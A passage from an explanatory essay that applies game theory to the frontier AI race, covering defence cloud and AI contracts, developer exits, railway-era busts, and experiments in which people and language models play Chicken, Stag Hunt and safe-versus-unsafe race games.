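In 2018 the US Department of Defense invited bids for a cloud-computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and planned to choose a single winner. Several of the bidders have since begun competing to build frontier models, and the records show who bid, who withdrew and who got the money.

Google withdrew from the bidding for the US Defense Department's JEDI cloud-computing contract in October 2018. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required security approvals. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle stayed in. The department ruled out IBM and Oracle in April 2019 and chose Microsoft that October. Amazon sued, and a court stopped work in early 2020. The department cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it divided a replacement contract, worth up to $9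 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Amazon refused to yield even after the buyer chose Microsoft, and Microsoft lost the contract because of the dispute. The buyer then divided a replacement contract among the competitors. Google received a share even though it had withdrawn from the original contest, so it lost little by yielding early.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI advanced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, rather than choosing a single winner. By February 2026 a dispute over surveillance and autonomous military use had put Anthropic's contract at risk. At the end of that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic went to court. It risked losing the business mainly because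 it would not accept the Pentagon's terms, not because of the cost of competing.

Governments often prefer several suppliers because they can bargain over prices and replace one that fails. In both contests the Pentagon decided how many companies could win, a number that is fixed in the basic games.

### The predictions and the record

In a game of Chicken, some firms should leave early, before they have lost much, because they expect their rivals to stay. The 2024 departures of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI fit this well, since all three faced rivals with far more money and left while they still had something to sell. But ten large developers remained two years later, which would not have happened if there had been room for only one. If the start-ups were playing Chicken, they were competing for one of several places in the market.

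The Prisoner's Dilemma predicts that nobody will leave. This has held so far for the five largest American developers, none of which has stopped training frontier models in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. That is weak support for the model, because most of the other games can also result in everyone staying. It would count against the model if a large developer quit while it could still raise money easily, but none has. Apple comes closest, but it never had a leading position.

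Developers that fit the pattern of a war of attrition, with long losses followed by exit or merger, are harder to find. Aleph Alpha left the race nineteen months before it merged with Cohere, so the two were no longer competing at the frontier by then. xAI's merger with SpaceX fits better in one way, because the cost of competing pushed xAI to join a richer company, but xAI stayed in the race.

OpenAI is now the best test of whether the race is a war of attrition. If investors refuse to fund its losses, the model predicts that it will cut back, sell itself or merge. If its losses shrink as revenue grows, the comparison was wrong from the start, because in a war of attrition, spending to stay brings in nothing until a rival leaves.

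Small developers probably leave more often than this record suggests, because a company that stops training large models and builds on somebody else's attracts less attention than one whose founders move to Microsoft. New developers have also entered. The models of exit described earlier start with a fixed number of competitors, so they cannot predict how many will remain when investors keep funding new ones.

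### If the boom ends in a bust

All these exits happened while demand for AI was growing, but a general bust would hit every developer at once. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution), Wheeler (2026) warns that such a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler draws a comparison with the American railways.

The United States had three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896. In the early 1870s railway spending peaked at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 per cent of the economy, according to Fortune (2026). In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank, which had financed one of the largest lines, set off a crash that bankrupted more than a hundred railways and began a five-year depression. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that a Brookings paper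 projects a larger share of the economy for AI. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend a little over 2 per cent of American output in 2026, so the projection must include other spending or assume much more growth.

Railways had to raise money from outsiders, while the largest technology companies at first paid for data centres mostly out of their profits. The technology companies now depend more on outside money, and West (2026) warned the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026 that AI companies increasingly relied on complex and opaque finance.

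Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, describes what followed the railway bust and two later ones.

| Industry | Bust | Who owned it afterwards | How long the equipment lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1873 | Seven groups controlled two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s | Decades |
| Electricity | 1932 | Regional monopolies by the 1940s | 40–50 years |
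| Telecoms | 2000–2003 | A handful of large carriers by the mid-2000s | Much of the fibre is still in use |

All three industries became more concentrated, which supports Wheeler's warning. But the railways took about thirty years to consolidate. J.P. Morgan put together the Southern Railway, one of the largest combinations, in 1894, after another crash, so the events of 1873 alone did not create the seven groups.

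Customers did better than investors in all three cases because the equipment outlasted its first owners. Suppose a railway costs 100 to build, earns 6 a year and owes its lenders 8 a year. It goes bankrupt, and a buyer who pays 50 for it then earns 12 per cent a year for decades. The buyer can charge low fares and still do well. Suppose instead that the asset is a hall of AI chips that will be useful for three years, and the bust comes after two. A buyer gets one year of service, then has to pay full price for new chips.

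Kshirsagar therefore doubts that cheap second-hand chips would help new developers compete, and argues that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough cash to keep replacing their chips through a bust. The argument is strong for chips but weaker for the rest of a data centre, because the building and its power connection can last for decades and a newcomer with money could buy those cheaply too. Kshirsagar also suggests that open-weight models could be the asset that survives, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after its developer has failed.

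The four companies might also be harmed. If Anthropic could not pay its bills, Google and Amazon would be among its largest creditors. They could accept shares instead of payment, much as railway lenders often became owners, and a bust would then strengthen them in the way Wheeler fears. But they would first lose an enormous customer, and a weaker supplier such as Oracle might need rescuing itself.

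*After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) reports that China's index of AI companies had dropped by about 40 per cent by early November, even as Chinese models gained a larger share of the world market. Lower share prices do not by themselves make people stop using a model, but they hurt companies that still need to sell shares. By July, DeepSeek had already raised more than $7 billion, Zhipu $4 billion and Moonshot $2 billion, though this may not be enough for a longer slump.

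Regulators may find absorption hard to prevent because it can happen without a takeover. Microsoft, Amazon and Google took the leaders and technology of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively, without buying the companies. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection still counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024. In a bust, an authority would often have to choose between letting a large company take over a failing developer and letting the developer close.

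## How people and AI models play these games in experiments

Experimenters can rerun a small game with a larger prize or a harsher penalty, which nobody can do with the AI race. They also know exactly which game their players are playing.

### Chicken and market entry

In *The Game of Chicken* (1966), Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah of the University of Michigan had pairs of students play Chicken repeatedly and varied the penalty for a collision. The students yielded more often when the penalty was larger. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of yielding also rises with the penalty.

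A long standoff seems to make people less willing to yield. *The long road to nowhere*, a 2012 article from CeDEx, the University of Nottingham's centre for experimental economics, describes an experiment in which hundreds of volunteers played for small cash prizes. Some pairs played Chicken once. Others played a version with up to four stages, in which the gap between winner and loser grew until the payoffs matched those of the single game. In the single game, 37 per cent of players carried on instead of backing down, compared with 79 per cent in the last stage of the longer game.

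The article suggests that players get used to danger when it grows in small steps. But the result could also arise because the most stubborn players are the ones who reach the last stage. Suppose that 37 per cent of people never back down, while the rest have an even chance of quitting at each of the first three stages and always quit at the fourth and last. Then 82 per cent of those who reach the last stage would carry on, even if nobody had got used to the danger. On either explanation, a rival that has already stayed through several rounds of spending is unlikely to yield in the next.

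Larger groups can come close to the equilibrium without coordinating. In a game that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in 1988, each member of a group decided whether to enter a market with a stated capacity. Entering paid less as more people entered. The players could not communicate, but the number of entrants was close to the equilibrium, and Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic."

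This is less reassuring for a contest between two or three firms. If 15 people each decide at random whether to enter a market with room for eight, the number who enter will typically differ from eight by about two, which costs each entrant a little. In a market with room for one, a single extra entrant causes a collision.

### Entrants who trust their own skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo changed the entry game by ranking the entrants. Entrants who ranked within the market's capacity shared $50, and each of the others lost $10. If the market had room for four and nine people entered, they would earn nothing in total. The ranking depended sometimes on chance and sometimes on skill at puzzles or a quiz.

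More people entered when skill mattered. The excess was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They predicted the number of entrants fairly well, but they seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

Founders and researchers at AI companies are self-selected in the same way, and this kind of confidence can turn a game of Chicken into one in which nobody yields. In the earlier example, two firms each spend 200 on a prize of 300, and each loses 50 on average if both stay. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 10 even if its rival stays, so both stay and together they lose 100.

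Some evidence suggests that business people are overconfident outside the laboratory too. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, but only 39 per cent gave businesses like theirs the same odds. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study that found overconfidence among experienced executives as well. Finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's return for the year, but the return fell within those ranges only 33 per cent of the time.

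Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry occurs because people like uncertain bets in fields where they feel competent, even if they do not overrate themselves. Their own experiment supports this. If they are right, showing a developer its true odds might not persuade it to leave the race.

Several later experiments found that too many people enter markets when the task is easy and too few when it is hard, probably because people assume that others will handle a hard task better than they will. Building a frontier model is very hard, so this bias may keep some newcomers out, but it is less likely to discourage a company that has already built several.

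### A race with safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested people in a game closer to the AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a company by one step, while an unsafe move advanced it by one and a half steps and earned more in that round.

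The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share it. Only the winner may then suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe.

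The table shows what each player would expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length, by always making the same move. The last column gives the share of people's moves that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | People's unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
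| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

If players had to choose one kind of move for the whole race, the first version would be a Deadlock and the other two would be Stag Hunts. Domingos and Han also built a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population. With its main settings, the model predicts that 99, 98 and 2 per cent of moves will be unsafe in the three versions, respectively. People's choices were much less extreme. The 338 participants in the main analysis played almost identically at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90.

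The prize may help explain why a high risk deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win. Even in the riskiest version, where constant unsafe play is a bad strategy, that single move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe had about a 70 per cent chance after the rival made an unsafe move. This association does not prove that the rival's move caused the player's choice, because both players' choices depend on everything that has already happened in the race.

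The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind chose unsafe more often. But among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 1965) reported a similar result with a different game. In that experiment, 64 pairs of male students played a Prisoner's Dilemma 55 times. Each player could cooperate by any amount from 0 to 20, and each unit lowered the player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. For half the pairs, the researchers described the choice as converting missiles into factories.

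By the last five rounds, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were hardly cooperating, and the other 21 were in between. The players' attitudes to risk and to international cooperation did not predict which group they ended up in. One active supporter of disarmament kept rearming at his partner's expense, and explained that the chance of a large gain was too tempting. Both experiments suggest that replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might affect a race less than changing what rival companies do.

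### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the two-company race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 of the human participants.

| Players | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
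| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People and models differed more than the averages show. People's choices varied widely at every level of risk, while most models stuck to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its choices made sense given the payoffs and changed much more with risk than people's did. However, each model played against a copy of itself, which makes it easier for both players to settle on playing safe than it would be against a stranger.

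The best predictor of a player's next choice also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the two companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

When the researchers changed the executive described in the instructions from very cautious to very risk-seeking, each model's share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played. So telling a model to act like a bold executive may show only how well it follows instructions.

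Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make a valid move without understanding the game. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to test comprehension first, though it doesn't show that stronger models make the same mistakes.

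The researchers also tried races with three, four and five companies, using only the two smallest OpenAI models and no people. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of companies.

The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two and nothing in a race of four, and it loses 0.2 points a round in a race of five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of a smaller reward for safety.

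### How models play three of the basic games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story has the structure of a known game, and each model again played against itself, this time only once. The table shows how often selected models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

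| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Several models that almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma did well in Chicken, where a collision is the worst result for both sides. The Chicken scores are slightly inflated because, in some stories, the total payoff is the same whether one side gives way or both do.

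The Stag Hunt scores cast more doubt on the idea that rivals will stop once they see that they both want to. On average, the models missed the outcome that was best for both players 43 per cent of the time. But they could not talk to each other or watch what the other did, and the plans for pacing AI are meant to make both possible.

Communication helped on average, but not in Chicken. The researchers added either messages between the players or binding contracts to the stories and tested them on six models. Collisions in Chicken rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Models often drove straight after learning that the other side would swerve, and they crashed when both did this. A promise to swerve is useful in Chicken only if the other side has not made the same promise and does not expect to exploit it.

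A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player worked much better. Across all the games, the mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 per cent.

The models' choices also depended on the wording. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models act more selfishly in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the share of best outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as numbers without a story, the models chose defection, the equilibrium move, 91 per cent of the time. The cooperation in the table therefore depends partly on the models treating the situation as a moral problem instead of a puzzle.

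### Loss-averse players who always crash

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which should make them more careful in Chicken. In the earlier entry game, where a firm gains 100 if it alone stays and loses 50 if both stay, each firm stays 67 per cent of the time. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a common estimate, the rate falls to 47 per cent.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates loss-averse players using that same estimate, so the "humans" in the study are computer programs. In its version of Chicken, when one player drives straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If they crash, each loses 10.

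When two programs that had all the payoffs played each other, they crashed every time. Each program works out how its rival would best respond to each of its own moves, as though the rival could see the move first. It therefore predicts that the rival will swerve if it drives straight. It does not account for the rival reasoning the same way, so both drive straight. Loss aversion did not cause the crashes.

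Programs that learned from experience did better. When they could remember the last two rounds, the programs in some pairs each swerved only about 60 or 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in the mixed equilibrium. Their average payoffs were still close to zero under two of the three methods for setting the point from which a player measures losses. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have crashed often enough to lose much more, so they had probably learned to take turns.

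### From the laboratory to the boardroom

We can learn little about companies from the exact percentages in the race experiment. The 56 per cent of moves that were unsafe, for example, is not an estimate of how often a developer will skip safety tests. Participants had two minutes a move and could win a few pounds, while a board deciding on a $50 billion data centre has months to think and a staff of analysts. But the finance chiefs' forecasts suggest that higher stakes do not remove every bias, and executives are mostly spending other people's money.

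Boards also get less practice than players in a laboratory, who can see the result of each round within minutes and adjust. A company may wait years to learn whether it has built too much, and it will have ordered its next data centre before then.

A company is also made up of several players. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, designed a game in which the members of two teams play Chicken within their own team as well as against the other. Similarly, if several executives at a company privately want to withdraw but the first to propose it will take the blame, each may wait for a colleague to speak up. Unlike a player in a laboratory, a company can replace the people who started the standoff. CeDEx recommends bringing somebody new into a deadlock because a newcomer has no past decisions to justify.

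The results for language models are weaker evidence about boards, since a few words in the prompt can reverse them. They would matter directly if companies let AI agents bid for computing power or negotiate with suppliers. Rival companies would often use different models, and Cobben and colleagues found that pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than models playing against themselves.

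The race experiment also leaves out the danger that worries people most about AI, a catastrophe that harms the loser as well as the winner. In the experiment, a setback hits only the winner, so a player who falls behind is safe. If the loser could suffer too, people might take more care, or they might take less if they thought their own restraint made no difference.
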